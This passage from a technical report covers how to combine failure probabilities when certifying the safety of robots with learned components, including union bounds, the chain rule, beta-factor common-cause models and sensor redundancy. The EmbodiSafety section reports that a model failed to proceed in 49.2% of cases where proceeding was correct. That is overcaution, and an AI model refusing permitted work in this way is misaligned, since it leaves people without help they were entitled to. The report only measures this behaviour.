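An assessor who knows only the individual probabilities can still bound the probability of at least one failure. It is at least the largest $f_i$ and at most the sum of all the $f_i$, known as the union bound (or 1, if the sum is larger). Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, proves that such bounds are the best possible by constructing the extreme cases. The probability equals the sum when no two dimensions fail on the same task, and it equals the largest $f_i$ when the weakest dimension fails on every task where any other dimension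 fails. The union bound can therefore overstate the risk by a factor of at most $n$, the number of dimensions.

### A caregiver robot with three layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies these rules to a service robot in an elderly-care home. A caregiver tells the robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone resting. A language model turns the instruction into a plan, which passes through three layers of checks.

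The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intent, the home's rules and ethical limits before the robot senses its surroundings. It would reject a plan that takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer uses sensor data to check that the robot is inside its ODD. In the example, it blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and allows a dim corridor at reduced speed. The functional layer controls the robot's motion. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the arm's force when the robot hands over a glass.

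Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the layer assumes and what it then guarantees with a certain probability. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, so the operational layer assumes what the user layer guarantees. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a safe system needs all three layers because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. The plan exists before the robot has sensed anything, the robot learns the state of the building only by looking, and it can monitor its movements only while moving.

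The layers are assigned success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so their failure probabilities are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. The combined failure probability depends on the rule used to combine them and on what else the assessor knows.

| Rule | Inputs besides the three success rates | Probability that all layers succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound (B1) | None | At least 0.770 |
| Product | Independence | 0.787 |
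| Pairwise correction (B2) | Each pair fails together on 2% of tasks | 0.830 |
| Inclusion-exclusion (B3) | As for B2, and all three fail together on 0.4% of tasks | 0.826 |
| Chain rule (B4) | Conditional success rates of 0.94 and 0.96, which replace 0.90 and 0.92 | 0.857 |
| Best case | None | At most 0.900 |

Bensalem and colleagues call all these inputs illustrative, and nobody measured them on a caregiver robot. The 0.95 is a compromise between the results of a tool that recalled 90.1% of the relevant rules in web tasks and another that stopped every hazardous action in tests with embodied agents. They based the 0.90 on language models that missed about 12% of out-of-domain text queries, assuming that a purpose-built checker would do a little better. For the 0.92, they cite experiments in which safety filters reduced violations, but they give no matching rate. The numbers are good enough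 to show how the combination rules work. Even at the highest estimate, the robot would be unsafe on one task in seven.

A series system cannot succeed more often than its weakest layer, so the best case is that layer's success rate, 0.90. If worn sensors reduced the operational layer to 0.75, the union bound would drop to 0.62. Raising the other two layers to 0.99 would raise the bound only to 0.73, and no improvement to them could raise the system's success rate above 0.75.

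### A lower bound that is really an upper bound

Bensalem and colleagues present B2 as a lower bound on safety. They start from the union bound and add back the joint failure rates of all the pairs:

$$0.770 + 3 \times 0.02 = 0.830$$

But their exact figure from the same inputs is 0.826, so 0.830 can't be a lower bound. The error comes from tasks on which all three layers fail. Each such task is counted three times in the sum of individual failures, then subtracted three times, once for each pair of layers, so it isn't counted as a failure at all. The formula can therefore understate the risk but never overstate it, which makes 0.830 an upper bound on safety. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (Patil and Tanaka, 2021) correctly states the standard result that the sum of the individual probabilities minus all the pairwise ones is a lower bound on the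 probability of any failure.

The mistake grows with the overlap. Bensalem and colleagues consider B2 valid for pairwise rates up to 0.077, but no pair that includes the user layer can fail together more often than the user layer fails, which is 0.05. If every pair failed together at that rate, B2 would be 0.92, which is higher than the success rate of the operational layer alone. The true figure would be 0.87. The mistake also grows with the number of dimensions. With five, a task on which all of them fail adds five to the first sum and belongs to ten pairs, so it counts as minus five failures.

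The Hunter-Worsley bound uses pairwise data safely. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) credits it to Hunter in 1976 and Worsley in 1982, and *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (2017) gives it in this form:

$$P(\text{any failure}) \le \sum_i P(F_i) - \max_{T} \sum_{(i,j) \in T} P(F_i \cap F_j)$$

Here $T$ is a spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the dimensions without forming a loop. The assessor subtracts the joint failure rates only for the linked pairs, and chooses the tree that makes the subtracted total largest. If $k$ dimensions fail on a task, the task adds $k$ to the first sum. Because the tree has no loops, it has at most $k-1$ links among those $k$ dimensions, so the task still counts at least once after the subtraction.

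A tree that connects the caregiver robot's three layers has two links, and the pairwise failure rate of 0.02 is subtracted once for each. The failure probability is therefore at most $0.23 - 2 \times 0.02 = 0.19$, so the probability that all layers succeed is at least 0.810. It is exactly 0.810 if the third layer fails whenever the other two fail together, whichever two those are. With all pairwise rates at 0.02, the true probability of success can range from 0.810 to 0.830.

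Bensalem and colleagues also hope to raise the floor of 0.770 by making the functional layer independent of the language model. They suggest deriving that layer's safety filter from a separate model of the robot's dynamics. Even if this made the user and functional layers independent, the two would fail together on $0.05 \times 0.08 = 0.4\%$ of tasks, and the floor would rise only to 0.774. A higher floor requires evidence that failures overlap, but separating the layers reduces overlap.

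Pairwise data can help greatly when failures overlap heavily. Patil and Tanaka treat a collision at each moment of a robot's route as a separate event. These events overlap because a robot that is inside an obstacle at one moment will probably still be there at the next. They planned 100 routes in random simulated environments and compared several bounds with 100,000 simulated runs of each route. The union bound differed from the simulated collision probability by an average of 41 percentage points, compared with 9 for the Hunter-Worsley bound. A faster version that links only consecutive moments was off by 10 points and took 0.18 seconds per route, compared with 47 seconds for the simulations.

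Misread instructions probably overlap with collisions less than collisions a moment apart overlap with each other. An assessor must also observe joint failures before subtracting their probability, and a system close to passing a strict test has hardly any failures to examine. The Hunter-Worsley bound is therefore most useful for failure rates of a few per cent or more.

### Two exact formulas with different answers

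Inclusion-exclusion and the chain rule are both exact, so they should give the same result for the same robot. Bensalem and colleagues get 0.826 from one and 0.857 from the other because the two sets of inputs describe different robots.

The chain rule starts with $0.95 \times 0.94 = 0.893$ for the probability that the user and operational layers both succeed. Given their individual success rates, this is possible only if they fail together on 4.3% of tasks:

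$$P(F_U \cap F_O) = 0.893 - (1 - 0.05 - 0.10) = 0.043$$

The inclusion-exclusion calculation uses 2% for the same quantity. With 2% throughout, the conditional success rate would have been $0.87/0.95 = 0.916$ instead of 0.94 for the operational layer, and $0.826/0.87 = 0.949$ instead of 0.96 for the functional layer. The chain rule would then also give 0.826.

The higher conditional rates are meant to represent the benefit of the user layer removing bad plans, which leaves easier ones for the later layers. Bensalem and colleagues say that whether this happens in a given deployment is an empirical question, but their numbers imply a very strong effect. When the user layer fails, the operational layer would have to succeed only 14% of the time, since $0.893 + 0.05 \times 0.14 = 0.90$. The 0.90 could instead come from tests on unfiltered plans, but then it is not the operational layer's success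 rate in the finished robot and doesn't belong in the union bound or the product for that robot. The gain of seven percentage points over the product is therefore an assumption of the example, not a result of the architecture.

An assessor can catch this kind of inconsistency by calculating the joint failure rates that the conditional rates imply and comparing them with the rates used elsewhere in the certificate.

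### The chain rule with measured rates

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports chain-rule figures from tests, although the tests used vision-language models and generated images rather than robots. Each model has to decide how a robot should respond to a situation, for example by proceeding, refusing, asking a question or taking precautions. The scoring checks, in order, whether the model chose the right type of response, identified the risk, and proposed an action that would deal with it. A model that fails one step gets no score for the next.

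On 1,092 single-image tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right type of response in 72.6% of cases. It identified the risk in 95.9% of those, and proposed suitable handling in 80.6% of the cases that were left:

$$0.726 \times 0.959 \times 0.806 = 0.561$$

This was the highest score among the 16 reference models. The benchmark also counts excessive caution as an error, so the remaining 43.9% is not a probability of harm. Claude failed to proceed in 49.2% of the cases where it should have, but wrongly proceeded in only 4.6% of the cases that called for refusal, a question or precautions. For a safety certificate, the assessor would have to define failure in each dimension as an unsafe outcome before combining the probabilities.

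The product rule and the union bound can't be applied to these data because both require the overall rate at which a model identifies risks, and the benchmark doesn't score risk identification when the model chose the wrong type of response. The chain rule requires only the data that a staged test records.

The chain rule adds nothing to the overall estimate when all the factors come from the same trials. Of 1092 tasks, Claude passed the first step on about 793, the first two on 760 and all three on 613. Multiplying $793/1092$, $760/793$ and $613/760$ gives $613/1092$, the share of tasks on which it passed all three steps, which a tester could have counted directly. The separate factors are still useful to the model's developer because they show where it loses points.

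The rule is more useful to an assessor when the factors come from different tests. A maker could test the user layer on a million written instructions and the moving robot on far fewer. The plans in the physical test would then have to be a fair sample of those the user layer handled correctly, or the second factor would not be the conditional rate the formula requires. Bensalem and colleagues describe estimating these conditional rates as an open problem, since each step of a language model's work depends on the steps before it. They regard their formulas as a target for certification and not yet as usable certificates.

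### What the evidence costs

When failures are rare, the product rule and the union bound give nearly the same total for a series combination. Suppose a robot has five dimensions, each with a failure probability of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ per task. The union bound gives a total of $10^{-4}$, and the product rule, which assumes independence, gives $0.99996 \times 10^{-4}$. The difference is four failures in a billion tasks, so an assessor gains almost nothing by assuming independence, and the number of trials matters much more.

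Suppose the assessor wants 95% confidence that the total failure probability is at most $10^{-4}$. The simplest method is to split this risk budget equally, as Concorde's certifiers did with their hundred failure conditions, so that each dimension may use $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The assessor has to split the confidence as well. Each test has some chance of passing a dimension that exceeds its limit, and the union bound applies to these chances too. Five tests at 95% confidence could include at least one wrong pass up to 25% of the time. Allowing each test a 1% chance of error keeps the total within 5%, and the number of failure-free trials per dimension is then

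$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.01}{2 \times 10^{-5}} \approx 230{,}000$$

Five separate tests of this length come to 1.15 million trials, which would take 80 days of non-stop work for an arm that handles 600 items an hour.

Joint scoring requires far less testing. The tester runs complete tasks, checks all five dimensions on each one, and records a failure if the system fails on any of them. Each task has a single outcome, so the earlier figure for a limit of $10^{-4}$ applies, which is about 30,000 failure-free tasks, or 50 hours for the same arm.

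This calculation makes no assumption about whether the dimensions fail independently, because the trials already include any overlap between failures that occurs in real use. The trials must still be independent of one another and representative of real use. Joint scoring can also cover dimensions that nobody listed if the tester counts any injury or dangerous contact as a failure, whatever its cause.

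Part of the difference comes from the crude way the equal split handles confidence. If the five tests use separate, independent trials and none of them records a failure, the assessor can treat them as one result. The probability of $n$ clean trials in all five tests is at most

$$e^{-n(f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_4 + f_5)}$$

The probability that all five tests are free of failures, with $n$ trials in each, drops to 5% when the sum of the failure probabilities is $3/n$. About 30,000 clean trials per dimension, or 150,000 in total, are therefore enough. This assumes that the tests are independent, which the tester can arrange. It does not require the dimensions to fail independently in use. This way of reducing the number of trials works only if all five tests are free of failures, and the total is still five times the number needed for joint scoring.

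An unequal split of the risk budget helps when some trials cost much more than others. The total cost is lowest when each dimension's share is proportional to the square root of its cost per trial. Suppose four dimensions can be tested in software and the fifth needs a physical robot, at 100 times the cost per trial. The fifth dimension should then get five sevenths of the budget. With the 1% error allowance, it needs about 64,000 trials instead of 230,000, while each of the others needs about 645,000. The total cost is over 60% lower than with an equal split.

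Joint scoring can't show that one dimension has a much lower failure probability than all dimensions combined. After 30,000 tasks without a failure, the bound for collisions alone is still $10^{-4}$. If a regulator sets a stricter limit for collisions than for dropped parcels, collisions need a separate, longer test.

### When one trial cannot cover every dimension

Joint scoring requires complete tasks, sampled as they occur in real use, in which the tester can observe every dimension. Some hazards rule this out. It would be unsafe to let a robot with unknown braking behaviour drive towards frail residents, so testers use dummies, soft obstacles or simulation for collisions. They may also stage a person stepping into the robot's path on every run to learn more from each one. These runs measure how the robot reacts when someone steps out, but they are not a random sample of tasks, so the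 rate at which the robot misreads instructions during them would be a poor estimate of the rate in real use.

Timing and ownership can also make joint testing impractical. A supplier may test a person detector before the robot exists, and a maker may want to use millions of text-only trials of instruction-following. Separate evidence is easier to reuse. If the maker replaces the gripper, it would have to repeat a joint test in full, but with separate tests it might be able to keep the instruction results and repeat only the grasping tests, provided that someone shows the change doesn't affect the other dimensions.

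Differing units are a smaller obstacle, since the assessor can convert a humanoid's hourly fall rate into a probability of falling per task before adding it to the other failure probabilities.

A trial that ends early because of a failure still has a complete joint score. For example, if the robot misreads an instruction dangerously and the tester stops it, the task has already failed. The collision rate is incomplete, however, because nobody learns whether the robot would also have collided with something. A trial is harder to score when a supervisor steps in because a collision looks likely. The outcome is then unknown, and the cautious choice is to count it as a failure.

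When the dimensions can't be scored jointly, the union bound is the safest way to combine separate results, because testing one dimension gives no information about how its failures overlap with failures in the others.

### Several properties from one model

Another way to keep the figures consistent is to calculate all of them from one model of the robot's behaviour. Dong, Zhao and Huang did this in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* for a small wheeled robot that learned by trial and error to navigate around obstacles. They used probabilistic model checking, in which software calculates the probability of specified events from a mathematical model of a system.

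Their model is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. One state represents negligible risk, with the robot more than three metres from any obstacle. Three more represent increasing danger as it gets closer, and the last is a crash. To estimate the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, they ran the robot many times and divided the number of such moves by all the moves out of state $i$:

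$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

A second, two-state chain represents whether the mission is still in progress. The software used the combined model to calculate the probability of finishing without a crash (safety) and the probability of finishing after reaching the most dangerous state (robustness). It also calculated how far the robot strayed from negligible risk during successful missions (resilience) and how many steps the robot took to reach the most dangerous state (detection). The paper also defines recovery time, but the available software could not compute it.

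All these figures come from the same chain, so they can't contradict one another as the two exact formulas did for the caregiver robot. But some of them aren't failure probabilities, and an assessor can't add a number of steps to a crash probability. Their main use is to show trade-offs. In the 2021 version of the paper, more sensor noise made the robot less safe and less robust but improved its scores for detection and resilience. Detection scored better because the robot got into critical situations sooner. Resilience may have improved partly because its definition leaves out missions that end in a crash, which tend to be the worst ones. A certificate that quoted only the resilience score would make a noisier sensor look like an improvement.

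The main weakness for certification is the amount of data. Dong, Zhao and Huang used 300 runs because the results had stopped changing much by then, and they gave no confidence intervals. If none of the 300 runs had ended in a crash, every estimated probability of moving to the crash state would be zero, and the estimated safety would be exactly 100%. The zero-failure bound for the same runs would allow a crash rate of up to one in 100 missions. The chain also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, so in this model a robot two metres from a wall has the same chance of crashing whether it is driving towards the wall or away from it.

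## When does assuming independence make a certificate too optimistic?

When failures tend to coincide, assuming independence overstates the risk of a series combination and understates the risk of a redundant one. The error in a series combination is small if failures are rare. In a redundant combination, the calculated risk can be far too low, as it was for the delivery robot when steam blinded both its camera and its scanner.

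### The direction of the error

Suppose two parts fail on a task with probabilities $f_1$ and $f_2$. The covariance $c$ measures how much more often they fail together than independence would predict:

$$c = P(F_1 \cap F_2) - f_1 f_2$$

It is positive if a failure of one part makes a failure of the other more likely, and negative if it makes it less likely. Rearranging this gives the probability that both fail. Subtracting that probability from $f_1 + f_2$ gives the probability that at least one fails:

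$$P(\text{both fail}) = f_1 f_2 + c$$
$$P(\text{at least one fails}) = f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2 - c$$

Assuming independence means setting $c$ to zero in both lines. Because $c$ has opposite signs in the two lines, if this is too cautious for one combination, it is too optimistic for the other by the same amount. *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra, 2025) proves this reversal for the lifetimes of two-part systems. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) derives it for groups of language-model agents and concludes that designers overestimate the benefit of redundancy when failures are positively associated.

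The absolute error is the same in both cases, but its importance is very different. Without any knowledge of the dependence, the probability that both parts fail has these limits:

$$\max(0,\, f_1 + f_2 - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; \min(f_1, f_2)$$

For rare failures, the probability that both sensors fail on the same task lies between zero and the smaller of their individual failure probabilities. The delivery robot's camera and laser scanner each fail on one task in 1,000, so the probability that both fail on the same task is between zero and 1 in 1,000.

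| How the failures are related | Delivery fails (either device fails) | Protection fails (both fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Independent | 0.001999 | 0.000001 |
| Never together | 0.002 | 0 |

Assuming independence gives a failure probability close to the worst case for the delivery, and the true probability can be lower by a factor of two at most. For the protection, the same assumption gives a probability near the best case, and the true one can be 1,000 times higher. Adding a third device with the same failure probability would raise that factor to a million, because the product of the failure probabilities would drop to $10^{-9}$ while the worst case stayed at 0.001.

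Negative dependence reverses both errors. A camera that fails only in the dark and a scanner that fails only in bright sunlight never fail together, so the pair protects people better than the product implies. The series product becomes slightly optimistic, by one delivery in a million, or 0.05% of the total. The gap is larger when failures are common, and could reach 1.7 percentage points for the caregiver robot.

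With three or more parts, positive dependence between every pair doesn't determine whether assuming independence understates or overstates the risk. For example, three sensors could often fail in pairs but never all at once. Multiplying their individual failure probabilities would then understate the risk of losing two sensors and overstate the risk of losing all three. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore use separate conditions for series and redundant systems. These conditions are equivalent only when there are two parts.

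### A voter with three sensors

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety framework for a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams. In one of its examples, with numbers simplified for explanation, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. This two-out-of-three rule lets the car brake even if one sensor misses the pedestrian, and keeps it from braking when only one sensor gives a false alarm.

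In 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues use the posterior mean under a uniform prior, which is $(k+1)/(n+2)$ for $k$ misses in $n$ encounters, so the miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the sensors miss independently, the probability of this is

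$$p_1 p_2 + p_1 p_3 + p_2 p_3 - 2 p_1 p_2 p_3 = 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

The last term is a correction for encounters that all three sensors miss, which the three products count three times instead of once.

If the misses are not independent, the same miss probabilities allow braking to fail in up to 3/1002 of encounters, or $3.0 \times 10^{-3}$, about 270 times the figure under independence. The limit is 3/1002 because the three miss probabilities add up to 6/1002 and every braking failure requires at least two misses. Braking fails this often if sensor 3 never misses alone, but shares a third of its misses with sensor 1 and the rest with sensor 2. Misses in pairs are worse for this voter than misses by all three sensors together. If the three sensors' misses overlapped as much as possible, braking would fail in only 2/1002 of encounters, because sensor 3's remaining misses would occur alone.

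Much weaker dependence can still make the estimate far too optimistic. Suppose wet snow on the front of the car blinds all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000, and all their other misses are independent. The snow adds $10^{-4}$ to the failure probability of roughly $10^{-5}$ from other causes, so the total is about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, roughly ten times the original figure. A test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal this, because it has a 90% chance of including no such encounter. Changing the rule so that the car brakes on any single detection would hardly help. If all misses were independent, this change would cut the failure probability to $6 \times 10^{-9}$, but with the snow it would still be about $10^{-4}$.

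Werling and colleagues use the voter to show how redundancy reduces the amount of test data needed. Testing the combined system as a black box would take about $10^5$ stops without a failure to reach the same estimate. Testing the sensors separately takes 1,000 encounters, which they describe as a reduction by a factor of 100. More exactly, the black-box test takes 91,000 encounters and the factor is 91.

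The whole saving depends on assuming independence. If the voter never failed in the 1,000 encounters, applying the same formula to its own record gives a failure probability of 1/1002, 91 times the figure calculated from the sensors. Both calculations use the same encounters, but only the sensor-based one assumes independence. Werling and colleagues justify the assumption by the sensors' different physical principles and make it only "in this first analysis". Their framework then models dependence explicitly.

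Even if independence holds, $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ is a mean, not an upper bound. The 95% upper bounds for the three sensors are about 0.0030, 0.0047 and 0.0063. Putting these into the formula gives about $6 \times 10^{-5}$, and all three bounds hold together with probability at least 85%.

Dependence makes less difference to a voting system whose components fail often. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a group of three language-model agents that each succeed on 61% of tasks, where the group succeeds if at least two agents do. The group's failure probability is 33.8% if the agents are independent, and about 37% under a joint distribution that matches the association they measured between agents. They present this as an illustration, since pairwise data do not determine the result for three agents. Understating the failure probability by about a tenth would rarely change a decision, but agents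 this unreliable would not be candidates for a safety function.

### Shared conditions

Two sensors can work on different physical principles and share no parts, yet still fail together because some situations are hard for both. Werling and colleagues mention stationary objects, which radar and lidar software sometimes fails to separate from the background.

Suppose radar and lidar each miss one stationary obstacle in 100 and one moving obstacle in 10,000, and that one obstacle in ten is stationary. Suppose also that within each group the two sensors miss independently. Each sensor's overall miss probability is

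$$0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.0001 = 0.00109$$

and the probability that both miss is

$$0.1 \times 0.01^2 + 0.9 \times 0.0001^2 \approx 1.0 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Squaring the overall miss probability gives $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, which is about eight times too low. Nearly all the double misses involve stationary obstacles, which are harder to detect than average, and squaring the overall probability doesn't account for this difference.

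An assessor can correct for this dependence by multiplying the sensors' failure probabilities within each condition, then averaging across conditions. Werling and colleagues do something similar when they estimate each sensor's performance separately for each hazardous scenario. The correction works only for conditions that someone has identified and measured. If dirty sensor covers also matter and nobody recorded them, the sensors' failures will still be dependent even when only stationary obstacles are considered.

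Shared conditions can also link a sensor to a different part of the machine. In another of their examples, rain shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detections and long braking distances tend to occur together. An analyst who models them as independent would underestimate the risk of a collision, even if each model were perfect.

### The beta-factor model

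Engineers can't list every shared cause of failure, so they often add a single allowance for all of them. The usual method is the beta-factor model, which divides each channel's failures into independent ones and common-cause ones that disable the whole redundant group. The beta factor, $\beta$, is the fraction of failures that are common-cause. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, attribute the model to Fleming and describe it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems.

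For two channels that each fail with probability $p$, the probability that both fail is approximately

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

The first term is the probability of a common-cause failure, and the second is the probability that two independent failures coincide. With $p = 10^{-3}$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the terms are $10^{-4}$ and $8.1 \times 10^{-7}$. The total is about $10^{-4}$, compared with $10^{-6}$ under independence.

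| Beta factor | Both of two channels fail | All of three channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 1% | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 5% | $5.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 10% | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 50% | $5.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |

Even with a beta factor of 1%, both channels are eleven times as likely to fail together as they would be if they were independent. A third channel adds almost nothing, because the common cause disables it as well. If each channel becomes ten times more reliable and beta stays at 10%, the pair becomes only ten times more reliable, rather than the hundred times expected under independence.

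Lagos and Ávila give typical beta factors of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values for channels that share an environment, design or maintenance. An assessor should be wary of using this range for learned software, because two identical copies of a network that process the same image make the same mistake, so their beta factor for network errors is 1. Networks that differ in training or architecture have a lower beta factor, but it has to be estimated from evidence about those networks.

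Assessors sometimes set beta with a scoring table. The one in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a paper on digital control systems in nuclear power plants, has eight sub-factors, each graded from A to E. The assessor looks up the points for each grade, adds them and divides the total by 51,000 to get beta. Grade A throughout gives 15,300 points and a beta of 0.3, while grade E throughout gives 51 points and a beta of 0.001. For the delivery robot's two devices, the probability of losing both would range from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, depending only on the grades. The table makes judgements consistent and open to challenge, but it can't replace data. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that analysts generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little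 about the common-cause part.

The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group. Suppose three channels each fail with probability $p = 10^{-3}$, and any given pair has a common-cause failure probability of $10^{-4}$. If each common cause disables all three channels, a two-out-of-three voter fails with a probability of about $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$. If each one disables only two channels, there are three such causes and the voter's failure probability is about $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$. But a system that needs only one working channel would be about 370 times less likely to fail in the second case than in the first. Lagos and Ávila also found that the number of components lost depends heavily on the model. In groups of 30 components with the pairwise beta factor fixed at 50%, the average number lost at the first failure ranged from about 2 to 15 across the models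 they compared.

The alpha-factor model is more flexible. For a group of $k$ components, it specifies the share of failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on up to $k$. It can therefore represent a shared cause that makes only some of the components fail, but more parameters must be estimated from the same scarce data.

### How correlation limits the saving in test data

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, describe dependence with the correlation $\rho$ between the failures of two networks. For small and equal failure probabilities, they get nearly the same relation as the beta-factor model:

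$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

Suppose the target failure probability for the pair is $10^{-6}$. If the networks are independent, each needs a failure probability of $10^{-3}$, which about 3,000 failure-free trials can support. With a correlation of only $\rho = 0.01$, each needs a failure probability of about $10^{-4}$, which takes about 30,000 trials. Testing the pair directly would take about 3 million. The correlation therefore lowers the reduction in trials per network from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 100. More generally, this factor can never be much more than $1/\rho$.

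To claim the full saving in this example, the assessor must also show that the correlation $\rho$ is no larger than about $10^{-3}$. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes roughly as many paired trials as testing the complete system, even if the true correlation is zero. Two independent networks would fail together about once in a million trials, so a tester needs millions of trials to distinguish that rate from one a few times higher. Those trials also test the complete system directly, which makes the independence argument unnecessary.

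### A monitored planner inside a series

Real robots contain both kinds of combination. A mobile robot might have a learned planner that proposes a path and a monitor that stops the robot if the path is unsafe. A collision requires both an unsafe path and a missed stop, so the planner and monitor form a redundant combination. Collision is also one dimension of a series combination, along with misread instructions and operation outside the ODD.

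Suppose the planner proposes an unsafe path on one task in 1,000, and the monitor misses one unsafe path in 100 when engineers test it with staged obstacles. The other two dimensions each have a failure probability of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Multiplying within the pair and adding across the series gives

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} + 2 \times 10^{-5} + 2 \times 10^{-5} = 5 \times 10^{-5},$$

which is half of a limit of $10^{-4}$. But the staged obstacles may be unlike the ones that confuse the planner. If the planner often fails because of glass doors, and the monitor has trouble with glass too, it might miss one in ten of the planner's unsafe paths. The collision probability is then $10^{-4}$ and the total is $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$, which is over the limit. If the monitor missed all of them, the total would be about $10^{-3}$.

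The assessor should treat the two steps separately. For the series, the union bound is enough. Within the pair, the assessor needs the monitor's miss rate on the planner's own unsafe paths:

$$P(\text{collision}) = P(\text{unsafe path}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{unsafe path})$$

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most one in 100 unsafe paths, engineers need to test it on about 300 unsafe paths, and it must catch them all. At one unsafe path per 1,000 tasks, the planner would need about 300,000 tasks to produce that many. Engineers can run the planner without letting it control the robot, record the sensor data and replay the unsafe cases to the monitor, so nobody has to be in danger.

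A certificate can also be too optimistic if it assumes that the response to a detected failure works independently of what caused the failure. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes to a stop when it detects a failure in its steering control. On a slippery road, the steering is more likely to fail and the brakes are less able to stop the car.

Bensalem and colleagues say that assuming independence under positive correlation overestimates the "joint failure probability". For their series of layers, this is correct only if "joint failure" means that at least one layer fails. Each layer also contains a guardrail and a fallback for when the guardrail can't keep the robot safe. Assuming that these two fail independently would underestimate the chance that both fail if, for instance, they relied on the same language model.

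### What an assessor can use instead

The safest option is to assume the worst case that the individual probabilities allow. For components in series, this is the union bound, which can be useless when the components are weak. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a series of four parts with 75% reliability each has a guaranteed reliability of zero. For a redundant pair, the worst-case failure probability is that of the better channel, so the second channel adds nothing to the guaranteed reliability. An assessor could reasonably accept this for a robot whose better channel meets the target alone, and treat the other channel as an unquantified extra margin.

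If the better channel does not meet the target, the assessor can give partial credit through a common-cause allowance. The certificate should then state the beta factor and the evidence for it, and show how the result changes if beta is several times larger. Fitting a more elaborate dependence model to test data still requires judgement. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example of three components that each succeed 60% of the time, in which any two succeed together 46.5% of the time. The one-factor Gaussian copula, a common statistical model, fits these figures exactly and implies that all three fail together on 20.4% of tasks. Another joint distribution with the same individual and pairwise figures gives 26.5%. More data of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around the copula's estimate but would not show whether the estimate is correct.

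Measuring joint failures avoids this problem. If the system has run from end to end, Bhardwaj and colleagues apply the Clopper-Pearson bound directly to its record. If it has not, they measure how often pairs or larger groups of components succeed together on the same tasks, then compute the lowest reliability that is consistent with those measurements, within their confidence intervals. For a four-stage system with 717 recorded tasks, the guaranteed reliability was only 24.6% using data on single stages and pairs, and rose to 41.2% when data on groups of three were added. They use the second method by default because wrongly declaring that the system ran end to end would invalidate the certificate, while failing to declare it only loosens the bound.

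Joint data can also justify a common-cause allowance. The maker of the delivery robot could check, for every camera failure, whether the scanner failed on the same task. If the scanner worked in all of about 30 camera failures, this would support a beta factor of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. At one camera failure per 1,000 tasks, collecting this data takes about 30,000 tasks and supports a probability of $10^{-4}$ per task of losing both devices. Supporting the $10^{-6}$ that independence gives would take about 3,000 camera failures with the scanner working each time, or about 3 million tasks.

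## Do the failures of learned components coincide in practice?

An assessor can't choose a beta factor or a correlation without evidence of how often real components fail together. The oldest evidence comes from conventional software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says its cost mostly confined it to safety-critical systems. People are now experimenting with it again because language models write code cheaply. The technique depends on the programs failing independently of one another.

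### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, worked separately to write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. To count as finished, each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

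Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure probability was 0.0007 per case. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two cases on which eight programs failed together.

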